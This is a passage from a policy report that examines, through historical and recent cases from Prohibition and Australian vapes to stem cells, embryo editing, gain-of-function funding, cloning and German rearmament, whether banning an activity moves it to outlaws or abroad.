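The last estimate has a standard error of 5.4 percentage points, so it is compatible with a rise or fall of around 10 per cent. It also comes from the state laws, not federal Prohibition, which affected every state at once and so left none for comparison. Only 13 of the state laws were "bone dry", meaning that they banned imports as well as manufacture and sale. In most of the others, drinkers could legally get alcohol from outside the state, so these milder laws may have created smaller illegal markets. In one version of the analysis,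 the strictest laws were associated with a 33 per cent rise in murders while the milder ones had no effect, but that result disappeared once Owens allowed for changes over time.

The abstract of the final paper, Owens (2011), keeps the main conclusion that murder did not increase on average. It also reports more homicides in dry states where support for legal drink was stronger, as one would expect if illegal markets cause violence. LSE's *Evidence from Prohibition shows that legalizing marijuana and ending the black market* (2014), a blog post on this research, attributes the lack of an average increase to a fall in drunken killings that roughly offset the extra violence in the illegal market.

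The ages of homicide victims support this. Owens (2014) argues that market violence mostly kills people in their twenties, while drunken violence kills people of all ages. As dry laws spread, a larger share of victims came from the middle of the age range, mainly in northern, urban states with large immigrant populations. The total number of homicides would not show this change.

Even in Chicago, gangs committed a smaller share of the killings than their reputation suggests. The Chicago Crime Commission listed 729 people killed "gangland style" in the surrounding county from 1919 to 1933. *Gangland Killings in Chicago, 1919-1933* (2013) checked that list against police records and newspapers. It ties only 40 per cent of the deaths to bootlegging and finds that 43 per cent had no connection with organised crime. The bootlegging deaths come to about 290, or 19 a year in a county of three to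 four million. That is roughly 0.5 per 100,000, compared with an average of 7.3 for all homicides in Owens's data. The count leaves out ordinary fights over bad liquor and unpaid debts, which might have added more deaths.

The studies disagree mainly because they measure different things. Miron estimates the effect of spending more on enforcement, while Owens estimates the net effect of passing a dry law, including any fall in drinking. Both could be right if a ban causes a lot of violence only when it is heavily enforced. Owens's design is the most convincing of the four for the net effect because it doesn't depend on a single national or city trend. Her evidence suggests that the liquor business became more violent, with more killings per gallon sold, but there is no good evidence that Americans as a whole were more likely to be murdered.

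### Poisoned drink

Lawful brewers and distillers had brands to protect and could expect inspectors. Bootleg liquor was often much worse, and often stronger, since spirits were easier to smuggle than beer. A reputation for quality still mattered in the illegal market. Prologue Magazine describes Bill McCoy, a sea captain who anchored off the coast with smuggled liquor that the public believed was the best available. But a speakeasy customer could not check whether a bottle had come from McCoy.

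The worst single poisoning came from a barely legal product. Jamaica ginger, or "jake", was a patent medicine that was mostly alcohol, and people without much money drank it. To discourage drinking it, federal rules required so much ginger that it was almost too bitter to swallow. Inspectors checked by boiling off the liquid and weighing what was left. Two Boston men, Harry Gross and Max Reisman, wanted an additive that would leave enough residue to pass the test without spoiling the taste. They chose tri-ortho-cresyl phosphate, an industrial plasticiser, apparently believing it was harmless. It damages the nerves that control the legs, and in 1930 it partly paralysed tens of thousands of people.

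Gross and Reisman were careless businessmen trying to get around a rule, and they didn't need bombs or bribed policemen to do it. The test they were trying to pass gave them a reason to add an untested ingredient. The legal drinks trade probably had people like them too, but its customers could buy better drinks than jake.

The government deliberately made industrial alcohol, another source of bootleg liquor, more poisonous. Since 1906, factories had been able to buy alcohol for paints, solvents and fuel free of liquor tax if the manufacturer added something to make it undrinkable. During Prohibition, bootleggers stole or diverted huge quantities and paid chemists to remove the additives. The Treasury responded at the end of 1926 by ordering manufacturers to add more poison, including roughly twice as much methanol, which can blind or kill. Officials knew some of this alcohol would end up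 in drinks.

Poisonous alcohol killed hundreds of people a year in New York City alone. The city's chief medical examiner, Charles Norris, publicly held the government responsible and noted that the victims were mainly people too poor to buy better liquor. Supporters of the policy replied that anyone who drank industrial alcohol had chosen the risk. The bootleggers who sold it were reckless, but they would have killed fewer people if their raw material had been less toxic. This part of the harm depended on how officials chose to enforce the ban.

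### Buchanan's defence of monopoly

In his 1973 essay "A Defense of Organized Crime?", the economist James Buchanan argued that if a product is harmful, a single criminal syndicate should be better than many competing criminals. Economists dislike monopolies because they restrict supply to raise prices, but Buchanan reasoned that the public should want the supply of a harmful product restricted.

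A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the price buyers will pay falls steadily as more liquor reaches the market, so that P = a − bQ, where Q is the quantity, and suppose each unit costs c to supply. Competing sellers expand until the price equals the cost, which happens at

Q = (a − c)/b

A monopolist picks the quantity that maximises profit, (a − bQ − c)·Q, and so stops at

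Q = (a − c)/2b

That is half as much. If harm depends only on how much people drink, the monopoly cuts it in half as well.

Chicago is a poor example of Buchanan's monopoly for most of the 1920s. UIC Today's *UIC author chronicles Chicago mob during Prohibition*, about a history by John Binder, counts Capone's gang as one of 12 major bootlegging mobs in the city at the start of Prohibition. The gang eventually gained a virtual monopoly over organised crime in northern Illinois, but only after the beer wars, which Northwestern University's *1926* describes as a particularly violent series of killings between rival gangs. Buchanan's model compares a market with many sellers to a market with one, and leaves out the fighting in between.

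This kind of rivalry can also restrict supply. A gang that has to pay gunmen and replace stolen trucks has higher costs, so it sells less liquor at a higher price. Violent competition might therefore have produced some of the benefit Buchanan expected from monopoly, but with much more bloodshed. And the monopoly could never cover the whole trade, because a syndicate that raised the price of beer gave those thousands of families more reason to make their own liquor.

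Later research suggests that criminal monopolies are uncommon in general. Reuter and Jonathan Rubinstein studied illegal lotteries, loansharking and bookmaking in New York in the mid-1970s, and found many competing operators where the police and public assumed that the Mafia was in control. Reuter later built a theory on that study in *The Organization of Illegal Markets*. An illegal firm has reasons to stay small, since every extra employee is a possible informer and the owner can't borrow from a bank or easily sell the business.

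The argument still has some force against the slogan about outlaws. The lawful brewers of 1907 were competing hard to open as many saloons as they could, and judged by quantity alone, they were more dangerous suppliers than a syndicate that wanted high prices. But Buchanan's essay compares one kind of criminal market with another, so it can't settle whether a ban is worthwhile.

### What happened to the bootleggers after 1933

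Repeal in December 1933 helps test why bootleggers had behaved badly. If the ban had selected people with a lasting taste or talent for crime, they should have stayed criminals when liquor became legal. If it had mainly offered high profits to whoever had the opportunity, many should have become ordinary liquor dealers.

Some bootleggers became lawful dealers. Joseph Reinfeld, who had run one of the biggest smuggling operations in New Jersey, went into the legal wine and spirits trade and sold his company to Seagram in 1940. Seagram belonged to the Bronfman family, who had sold large amounts of Canadian liquor to American bootleggers during the ban. These men's suppliers, customers and experience of distribution remained useful in the legal trade.

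Others moved to different rackets. Moe Dalitz, a bootlegger in Cleveland, went into illegal casinos and later ran legal ones in Las Vegas. *1920s The World of the Bootlegger* (2012) lists legal distilling, lotteries, casino gambling, untaxed liquor and union racketeering among the trades that former bootleggers dominated. EBSCO's *Gangsters of the Prohibition era* adds drug trafficking.

Gangsters had begun moving into other rackets well before Repeal. Landesco wrote in 1929, as quoted on a University of Michigan student site, that gangsters who first became prominent in liquor had found that they need not confine themselves to beer, and that bombs and machine guns worked equally well against a trade union or a lawful business. Liquor profits had paid for organisations that had other uses, so a count of the harm from illegal liquor would leave out what those organisations did next.

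The violence between liquor gangs seems to have faded more easily. After Repeal, the Chicago Crime Commission dismissed the idea of new gang wars, saying there was "nothing left to fight about" (quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Crime Crusade*). The commission had campaigned against gangsters and might have been inclined to declare victory early, but its reasoning is sound, because brewers who could sue over a beer route no longer needed gunmen to protect it.

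So opportunity explains much of the violence, but people who had become good at violence kept looking for uses for it. The split between lawful dealers and racketeers is also an imperfect measure of character, because the Federal Alcohol Administration Act of 1935 denied federal permits to produce, import or wholesale liquor to anyone with a felony conviction in the previous five years. Some bootleggers may have stayed in crime because they could not get a permit. Torrio and Colosimo had been running brothels before 1920, so at least part of what the gangs did later would have happened without Prohibition.

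### Vapes and tobacco in Australia

Australia's restrictions on nicotine vapes are a partial parallel to Prohibition. The country began requiring a prescription for them in October 2021, but many shops kept selling them, often with labels that omitted the nicotine. The government banned imports of disposable vapes in January 2024 and soon extended the ban to all vapes outside the medical system. Since July 2024, only pharmacies have been allowed to sell vapes, and since October 2024, adults in most of the country can buy low-strength ones there without a prescription.

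The federal Illicit Tobacco and E-cigarette Commissioner estimated that the great majority of vapes sold in 2024–25 were illegal. Much of that share comes from the ban itself, which makes every vape sold in an ordinary shop illegal, so the estimate can't show whether the ban has reduced harm.

The same official put the illegal share of the tobacco market at more than half, although cigarettes are legal. They carry a very high tax, which reached about A$1.40 per cigarette in 2025, or A$28 on a packet of 20. A smuggler who avoids the tax can sell far below the legal price and still make a large profit.

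In the state of Victoria, police have linked well over 100 arson attacks since March 2023, mostly on shops, to a fight between criminal groups over illegal tobacco. The attacks started about ten months before the first of the 2024 vape restrictions, so those restrictions can't have caused the conflict, although they may have made it more profitable. The timing doesn't rule out the earlier prescription rule as a cause, because that rule had already pushed much of the nicotine vape trade outside the law.

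It is hard to separate the two causes any further because the same gangs supply both products and the same shops often sell them, so burning down a tobacconist hits both trades. New Zealand is a rough comparison. It also taxes tobacco very heavily, but it lets shops sell vapes to adults and has not had a similar wave of arson. Australia's vape restrictions may therefore have made the violence worse by closing off a legal alternative to expensive cigarettes. But the two countries' gangs, ports or policing could also explain the difference, and comparing only two countries can't show which explanation is right.

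## Where researchers go when their work is restricted at home

A national ban on research may only change where the work happens, because anyone can read a result published in another country. Research relocates more easily in this respect than liquor production did during Prohibition, when Canadian whiskey had to be smuggled over the border to reach American drinkers. The ban's effect on total harm depends on how much of the work it ends resumes abroad (m in the inequality) and how much harm that work does there (hA).

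Where restricted work goes, and who does it, depends on whether scientists, procedures or money cross the border. Emigration tends to favour scientists with good reputations, because they need a foreign employer, who will look at their record, and must then work under the new country's rules for years. A clinic that wants to carry out one forbidden procedure can choose a country for its weak rules, and the doctors can fly home afterwards, so this route favours people who want to avoid oversight. Funders can also send money abroad without anyone emigrating, which favours foreign laboratories that already have the right skills and samples.

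### American stem cell scientists after 2001

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any kind of cell in the body. In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin became the first to isolate human embryonic stem cells, using a method that destroyed the embryos. Congress had already barred federal money from research that creates or destroys human embryos, so Thomson relied on funding from Geron, a biotechnology company. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, but only on existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory. The limit lasted until March 2009.

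The US restriction on federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research was much weaker than a ban. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, point out that it did not restrict private, state or local money. A laboratory that used both federal and private money had to keep the work funded by each physically separate, which was expensive, but a scientist with enough private funding could continue legally in most states. Scientists did not have to emigrate to avoid prison, so the case probably understates how many would leave under a criminal ban.

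The best-known emigrant was Roger Pedersen of the University of California, San Francisco. He had applied for a stem cell grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research. Vaughan (2012) recounts that NIH telephoned him in early 2001 to tell him it was ending his application. All his stem cell funding then came from Geron and a matching state university grant, and he feared that Geron would lose interest. In April he had to suspend privately funded work on campus, according to Times Higher Education's *US fears brain drain to UK* (2001), and in July he announced that he was moving to Cambridge. He clearly left because of the uncertainty before Bush's decision, which came a few weeks after his announcement.

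Pedersen moved to Britain, where the state supervised his work more closely. Some years later, he told a San Francisco conference by video that British regulation was "perhaps the strictest one in the world", BioWorld reported. Anyone in Britain who wanted to derive a stem cell line from an embryo needed a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, and breaking its terms could mean prison. Mayor's *Human stem cell research gets green light* describes the authority granting the first two licences for this work. Privately funded scientists in most American states needed no such permission.

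Whether that made hA lower than hL depends on which harm the restriction was meant to prevent. If the harm was careless or secret experiments, British licensing reduced it. But Bush's supporters objected to the destruction of embryos, and to them an embryo destroyed under licence in Cambridge counted the same as one destroyed in San Francisco, so every scientist who emigrated and continued the work offset part of the policy's benefit.

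Few scientists seem to have followed Pedersen. Aaron Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, surveyed American stem cell scientists and a comparison group in less contentious fields for *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006). Heads of stem cell laboratories were 5.3 times as likely as their counterparts to have received a job offer from abroad in the previous year, according to passages quoted in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006). About 12 per cent of these laboratory heads had at least one foreign and one domestic offer. The offers came disproportionately from countries and states with permissive policies.

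Job offers don't show that scientists left, however, and stem cell researchers may have received them because universities everywhere wanted to enter a fashionable field. The addresses on scientists' papers are a better guide to who left. Among researchers who worked on human embryonic stem cells and changed cities, the share going abroad rose in 2003, by an amount within the margin of error, and then fell back. Many who wanted a friendlier place to work could find one inside the United States. In November 2004 Californians voted to spend $3 billion on stem cell research, partly, Vaughan explains, because Pedersen's departure had made them fear losing other scientists. Among the researchers who changed cities, the share choosing California rose from about 5 per cent in 2003 to 12 per cent in 2006.

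Language, family and colleagues also influence which country scientists choose, which limits how many will leave because of a restriction. *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* finds that permissive policies helped predict which countries scientists preferred, but that China appealed mainly to members of the Chinese diaspora. Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, notes that most policy analysts had thought large-scale migration to Britain unlikely.

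### What happened to the research itself

Work can move abroad even if scientists don't, because teams in other countries can take it up. In *An international gap in human ES cell research*, Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006) found 132 papers published through 2004 that used or derived human embryonic stem cells. After 2002 the rest of the world was publishing significantly more of them than the United States, and they warned that the country was falling behind. But American institutions were still entering the field, making up 32 of the 74 that published their first such paper in 2003 or 2004. Only 19 of the 132 papers involved lines ineligible for federal money, and much of that work took place abroad or in international teams.

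Other countries were catching up with the United States in many sciences, so a gap in stem cell research alone can't show that the policy caused it. Furman and colleagues therefore compared stem cell research with RNA interference, a way of switching genes off that also took shape in 1998 and faced no special funding limit. They counted later papers that cited the founding work in each field, and compared American with foreign papers before and after 2001. Overall, American stem cell research fell 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. The gap was about 59 per cent in 2002–2003 and 29 per cent in 2004–2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

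Some of the fall may not be due to the policy. American output had already dropped by half in 2001 relative to the comparison, and papers usually appear at least six months after the work begins. Furman and colleagues attribute the early drop to uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election, but papers from the first months of 2001 would mostly report work that started before anyone knew who had won.

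Researchers at the top 25 American universities had almost caught up after 2003, while those elsewhere recovered only partly. Harvard, for instance, set up a stem cell institute in 2004 that had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers written with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards. The people who carried on were mainly those with wealthy universities or good international contacts, which fits poorly with the claim that restrictions favour the unscrupulous. Wealth is little evidence of character, but these scientists were working openly and within the law.

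Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, reach a more relaxed conclusion. They counted 1,847 papers up to 2010 and found no significant effect on the total amount of American research. The two findings are compatible, because a few bad years early in the decade, when there were few papers anywhere, make little difference to a total dominated by later ones. Vakili and colleagues also sorted other countries by whether their laws or prevailing norms constrained the research:

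| Share of papers, to 2010 | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with constraints | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| Countries with flexible policies | 54% | 43% | 37% |

The constrained countries, which included Germany, Japan and Italy, typically made the research illegal. Their share of it was less than half their share of the comparison fields, so stricter national rules seem to have led many scientists to leave the field. Public disapproval could also have kept scientists away, since countries where people object to embryo research are more likely to ban it. The flexible countries' larger share suggests they took up some of the work, though their share would also rise if other countries did less.

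American scientists used foreign partners to get around the part of the policy that affected them most. Vakili and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Moon and Cho, which found that American work on deriving new cell lines fell and that Americans collaborated unusually often on that task with countries that had flexible rules. An American team could do the work allowed at home while its partners derived the cells.

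In January 2026, NIH (2026) paused new submissions to the registry of human embryonic stem cell lines that federally funded scientists may use. Its parent department, HHS (2026), said scientists could continue to use lines already approved. The International Society for Stem Cell Research warned that the pause could stall decades of research, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*. As in 2001, the limit applies to federal money, and the earlier experience suggests that well-funded American laboratories will seek other funders before they consider moving abroad.

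### One procedure in Mexico

John Zhang, who ran the New Hope Fertility Center in New York, moved one step of a procedure abroad and kept his practice at home. His patient, a Jordanian woman, carried a mutation in her mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Children inherit mitochondria from their mothers, and she had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, a fatal disease of the nervous system. In a technique called mitochondrial replacement, Zhang's team put the nucleus of one of her eggs into a donor's egg whose nucleus they had removed, then fertilised the result. A boy was born in April 2016, with almost all his genes from his parents and most of his mitochondria from the donor.

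Zhang could not lawfully have started the pregnancy in the United States without permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a clinical trial. Since December 2015, some months after the pregnancy began, Congress has forbidden the FDA to consider applications for trials in which researchers deliberately create or alter a human embryo to include a heritable genetic change. Zhang told New Scientist that he had gone to Mexico because "there are no rules" there. But his team had put the egg together in New York and sent the frozen embryo to Mexico, where doctors transferred it to the mother's womb.

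The legal scholars César Palacios-González and María de Jesús Medina-Arellano argued in 2017 that Mexico did have rules, and that the procedure had broken federal regulations allowing research on assisted reproduction only to treat infertility. If they are right, the procedure was illegal and Mexico didn't enforce its law. Someone looking for the easiest place to work would have trouble telling an unenforced law from no law, and so would anyone trying to estimate m.

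In August 2017 the FDA warned Zhang by letter that he could not legally carry out the technique in the United States or export the embryos, and told him to stop marketing it. His company had been advertising it to patients, even though he had earlier assured the agency that he would not use it in the country without permission. Zhang had moved only the procedure abroad. His clinic, licence and income were in New York, which gave the FDA some power over him, and a regulator willing to go further than a warning could use that power. The FDA would have had far less power over a doctor who had emigrated.

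Zhang's defenders can point out that the mother had no good alternative. Britain had legalised mitochondrial replacement in 2015, but its regulator did not license a clinic to offer it until 2017. The benefit of a healthy child belongs in any estimate of hA. But doctors learn more from patients they can follow for years, and the boy's parents declined further mitochondrial testing unless it would benefit him. The licensed team in Newcastle, which reported in 2025 that eight babies had been born after the procedure, has a programme to monitor their development. Clinics elsewhere also began offering related techniques for ordinary infertility, where the case for them is much weaker, and one in Kyiv announced a birth in January 2017.

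### He Jiankui's edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable CCR5, a gene that HIV usually needs to enter cells. Their father had HIV, but fertility clinics could already prevent infection safely by washing the sperm. The edits did not reproduce the natural variant that protects some people from the virus, and one twin kept a working copy of the gene. A third edited child was born in 2019.

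He Jiankui's case is evidence of weak enforcement in China, though people often cite it as proof that banned science moves to permissive countries. He was a Chinese scientist at a university in Shenzhen, and no foreign ban had driven him there. Chinese guidelines from 2003 also forbade anyone to start a pregnancy with a genetically altered embryo, so in this report's terms he was an outlaw actor in his own country.

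He Jiankui had trained in the United States. Michael Deem, his former doctoral supervisor at Rice University in Texas, told the Associated Press that he had been in China when some of the experiment's volunteers gave their consent. Deem's lawyers later said that he had not carried out human research on the project. If an American scientist did contribute work that he could not have done at home, that part would count as relocation, but He Jiankui led the experiment.

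He Jiankui had to deceive people to carry out his embryo-editing experiment. A Shenzhen court found that he and two colleagues had forged ethical review papers and arranged for other men to take blood tests in place of the fathers, because the rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment. In December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine without a licence. China has since made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo. The earlier guidelines were clear about what they forbade but carried few penalties, so scrupulous scientists obeyed them and a reckless one took the chance. The case largely fits the claim that bans leave a field to the unscrupulous, but the guidelines did not create the opportunity. Without them, He Jiankui could have done the same thing openly, and others could have joined him.

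### Companies in search of a jurisdiction

Several American start-ups want to edit embryos commercially, and at least two have reportedly considered working abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, a San Francisco company with $30 million in funding, had looked at places where it could work legally, including the United Arab Emirates. Its backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Preventive said it would first study whether editing can be made safe and would not rush to start a pregnancy. Another start-up, Bootstrap Bio, has reportedly considered Honduras. A third, Manhattan Genomics, has also said it wants to prevent inherited disease by editing embryos.

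Privately funded laboratories can already edit embryos for research in much of the United States. The companies would need a foreign jurisdiction to start a pregnancy, which American law blocks. At the start of 2026 none of them had announced one, so there is evidence that they intend to relocate but not yet that they have done so.

These companies differ from He Jiankui in that they work openly. A company with well-known investors has a reputation to lose and can afford good scientists, and it might choose a country willing to write careful rules. But it also has a commercial reason to prefer the country with the fewest requirements, and a small country that hopes to attract an industry may find it hard to refuse its only applicant. The unilateralist's curse applies among countries, since a company needs approval from only one of about 200 governments. Three professional societies for cell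 and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium in May 2025, but their members are mostly people who would comply with restrictions anyway.

### Paying for risky virus research abroad

The gain-of-function research that worries governments makes a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for such experiments on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. It wanted time to weigh the risk of an accident against what the experiments might reveal about future pandemics. NIH later exempted some of the affected projects. The pause ended in December 2017, when a new review system replaced it.

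Like the stem cell policy, the pause restricted federal money and left private work alone. American funding for the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China does not appear to have begun as a way around the pause, although a popular account holds that American officials sent the research there for that purpose. NIH's grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied how viruses pass from animals to people, started in June 2014, four months before the pause. EcoHealth passed about $600,000 to the Wuhan institute over five years. It chose the institute because scientists there, led by Shi Zhengli, had long experience collecting coronaviruses from Chinese bats.

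In 2016 NIH asked EcoHealth whether the pause applied to the NIH-funded experiments it planned with the Wuhan scientists, which would combine parts of different bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth argued that it did not, because nobody had shown that these viruses caused disease in people. NIH accepted this argument on the condition that the work stop at once if any combined virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In one experiment, mice with a human version of the receptor the virus uses became sicker from a combined virus than from the original. NIH told Congress in October 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report this result promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had included the result in a 2018 progress report.

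People still disagree about whether the experiment counts as gain-of-function research. It made a virus more harmful to those mice, which meets a broad definition, but NIH maintained that it fell outside the narrower definition in the funding rules. NIH had little control over the work. The agency depended on EcoHealth, its grantee in New York, for information about the Wuhan laboratory, and the Wuhan institute did not hand over its laboratory notebooks when NIH asked for them. In 2023 the health department's inspector general criticised both NIH and EcoHealth for poor monitoring. Shi has said that her group did some of its coronavirus work at biosafety level 2, which many scientists consider inadequate for such work.

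None of this shows where COVID-19 came from. NIH says the viruses in the experiments it funded were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have become it. American intelligence agencies are divided between a natural origin and a laboratory accident, mostly with low confidence. An expert group convened by the World Health Organization concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence favours a spillover from animals. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information it asked for. The weaknesses in supervision are worth fixing whichever explanation is correct.

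In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order ending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. The order also pauses such funding in the United States until the government has a new policy. Violators could lose federal grants for up to five years.

The order can reduce the harm from research that the United States funds, but its effect on total harm depends on whether other funders step in. The American share of the Wuhan institute's budget was small, and a government that values the research can easily replace $120,000 a year. NIH enforced its conditions on the 2016 experiments poorly, but a laboratory that takes no American money isn't bound by such conditions at all. A laboratory in a poorer country, without a rich government to support it, might have to stop the work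 altogether if it lost a grant.

### Why nobody has verifiably cloned a person

Reproductive cloning seems to contradict the claim that banned science always turns up somewhere else. After scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell, dozens of countries outlawed the creation of cloned babies. Several people promised to create them anyway. Richard Seed, a physicist from Chicago, said in 1998 that he would go to Mexico if the United States stopped him. Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor, claimed in 2002 that women were pregnant with clones. In December of that year Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve, but it never allowed independent DNA tests. Panayiotis Zavos, a fertility specialist in Kentucky who had once worked with Antinori,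 said in 2009 that he had transferred cloned embryos to four women, without a successful pregnancy.

Nobody has verified a single birth. According to the slogan, bans should have handed the field to people like these men and Clonaid. They had countries to go to, so either the bans worked unusually well or something else stopped them.

For the first 16 years, technical difficulty is enough to explain why no cloned baby was born. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. In humans, even capable scientists working lawfully failed at the early steps. Geron had wanted Pedersen to make stem cells from cloned human embryos, and as late as 2012 Pedersen told Vaughan that nobody had managed it. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk used more than 2,000 human eggs and claimed success in 2004 and 2005, but his results were fraudulent. A team in Oregon finally succeeded in 2013. Until then, even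 a country with no law against cloning would have been unlikely to produce a cloned baby.

In January 2018 scientists in Shanghai reported the first two monkeys cloned by Dolly's method, which made technical difficulty a weaker explanation for why no one is known to have cloned a person. They had transferred 79 embryos to 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy infants, both from fetal cells. Their attempts with adult cells produced two infants that soon died. Someone who wanted to clone an adult person would therefore need many egg donors and surrogates, and should expect miscarriages and dead babies. A rich and ruthless person could pay for this, but keeping it secret would be hard.

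Weak demand for human cloning probably matters as well. The mother who went to Zhang wanted a healthy child related to both parents, which his technique offered. Most infertile couples can have a child without cloning by using donated eggs or sperm, and a clone of someone who has died would be a different person. There was still some demand, and in 2001 a former West Virginia legislator was paying Clonaid to try to clone his dead baby son. FDA inspectors visited the company's laboratory, he withdrew his support, and Clonaid agreed not to attempt human cloning in the United States.

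That case is the best evidence that regulation contributed, even though the United States had no federal statute against reproductive cloning and still has none. The FDA claimed authority over the procedure instead. Given how often cloning failed in 2001, though, the inspectors almost certainly prevented a series of failed pregnancies rather than a birth. Since 2018 the bans have probably done more, because they keep away the competent fertility clinics whose experience a would-be cloner needs. Nobody can tell how much more while so few people want a cloned child. Mitochondrial replacement also involves moving a nucleus into a donor's egg, but it works far more often and desperate families want it. Zhang took it abroad even before Congress ruled out trials in the United States.

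## Banned weapons work carried on abroad or in secret

Governments can also send forbidden work abroad, and they can pay for much more of it than a fertility clinic can. The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed in 1919 after losing the First World War, limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned the country from having an air force, tanks, submarines or poison gas. Allied inspectors could search factories and barracks inside Germany but had no authority in the Netherlands, Sweden or Soviet Russia, where the German army and navy kept small groups of specialists at work.

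### How Germany evaded the Treaty of Versailles

The German navy wanted to keep its submarine designers from taking other jobs. In July 1922 German shipbuilders set up an engineering office in The Hague under a Dutch name, Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw. According to War History Online, a popular history site, it was a shell company that the navy helped to finance, and the arms manufacturer Krupp eventually sent 40 engineers there. Hans Techel, who headed the engineering staff, had led Krupp's submarine design team since 1907, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog.

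The Netherlands had been neutral in the war and was not a party to the treaty, and Dutch shipyards gained orders from the arrangement. The office designed two submarines that a Rotterdam yard built for Turkey, and others for yards in Spain and Finland. One of the Finnish boats was the prototype for the Type II, a small coastal submarine of which Germany later built 50. Germany commissioned the first Type II in June 1935, eleven days after Britain agreed to let Germany have submarines again. German engineers, barred by the treaty from this work at home, also helped Japan design its early long-range submarines.

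The German army's main host was Soviet Russia, which was diplomatically isolated and short of modern weapons. The two countries signed a treaty of trade and friendship at Rapallo, Italy, in April 1922. HistoryNet describes a secret annex, signed two months later, that provided for joint aircraft and ammunition factories, a poison gas plant, and schools for tank and gas warfare. The Germans wanted somewhere to practise out of the inspectors' sight, and the Soviets wanted German technology and training.

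Germany ran a flying school at Lipetsk, south-east of Moscow, from 1925 to 1933. Junge points out in *Lipetsk, the hidden German flying school* that the Treaty of Versailles banned most arms imports as well as an air force, so even finding aircraft was difficult. The German army bought 50 Dutch Fokker fighters through an intermediary and shipped them to Russia. The school trained about 120 fighter pilots and 100 observers, many of whom rose to senior posts in the Luftwaffe, the air force that Hitler's government announced in 1935. But the Luftwaffe needed thousands of pilots, and most of its early recruits had learned to fly inside Germany, in gliding clubs, civilian flying schools and the national airline.

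The tank school at Kama, near Kazan on the Volga, was smaller. The two armies agreed on it in 1926, but teaching started only in 1929. A few dozen German officers passed through before it closed in 1933, and about a dozen of them later became generals. German companies built around ten experimental tanks, called them tractors and sent them to Kama for testing. None went into mass production, and the first tank Germany made in quantity, the Panzer I, owed more to a British design. Kama's main contribution was a group of instructors who had commanded tanks.

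Germany gained least from its work on gas. Vandenbroeck, who runs a history website, describes the army's official chemical programme in 1925 as very small, with three sites in and around Berlin. The gas plant planned in Russia never worked properly for the Germans. In 1928 the army opened a test site called Tomka, also near the Volga, where a few dozen Germans tried out gas weapons with Soviet colleagues. Germany's big advance in this field came in 1936, three years after Tomka closed, when a chemist looking for insecticides discovered nerve agents. Germany never used gas on the battlefields of the Second World War.

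Sweden, another neutral country, hosted German companies rather than soldiers. Krupp acquired a large stake in the arms manufacturer Bofors in exchange for patents, and sent gun designers to work there. Historians usually credit these designers with early work on the 88 mm anti-aircraft gun, one of Germany's most effective weapons in the next war. The aircraft company Junkers assembled military planes near Malmö. Heinz Guderian, who became Germany's best-known tank general, first drove a tank during a visit to Sweden in 1929. By the time Sweden restricted foreign ownership of arms companies in the mid-1930s, Krupp could do the same work in Germany.

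None of this stayed secret for long. In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian reported on the German army's dealings with Moscow, a Social Democrat denounced them in parliament, and the government fell. The cooperation continued anyway, and both Kama and Tomka opened after the exposure. The Allies withdrew their inspectors from Germany in January 1927. China cracked down on CFC-11 within a year or so of the first published measurements, but no government with power over the German army wanted to act on what the newspapers had reported.

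### Did the ban delay Germany or only move the work?

The treaty greatly delayed German rearmament because very little of the banned activity moved abroad. Germany handed over more than 170 submarines after the war and then had none for almost 17 years. The secret schools trained a few hundred people, and Kama had ten tanks, compared with the roughly 3,000 that Germany had in September 1939. Measured in weapons or trained men, the share of ended activity that resumed abroad (m in the inequality) was tiny.

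The German army's own plans suggest that the Treaty of Versailles was holding it back. From 1928 it was secretly preparing to equip 16 divisions for wartime, against the seven infantry divisions that the treaty allowed. Some of the delay might have had other causes, since Germany in the 1920s could not have afforded a large modern air force, and many of its politicians did not want one.

Germany's expertise moved abroad, and expertise takes longer to replace than machines. Without the designers in The Hague and the instructors from Kama, Germany would probably have needed another year or two after 1933 to produce usable submarines and tank units. Feldgrau's *German Military in the Soviet Union 1918-1933*, an enthusiasts' history, argues that the Germans took far more from the Soviets than they gave. Even so, Soviet officers and engineers learned from the Germans at all three sites, so the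 ban also helped arm the Soviet Union.

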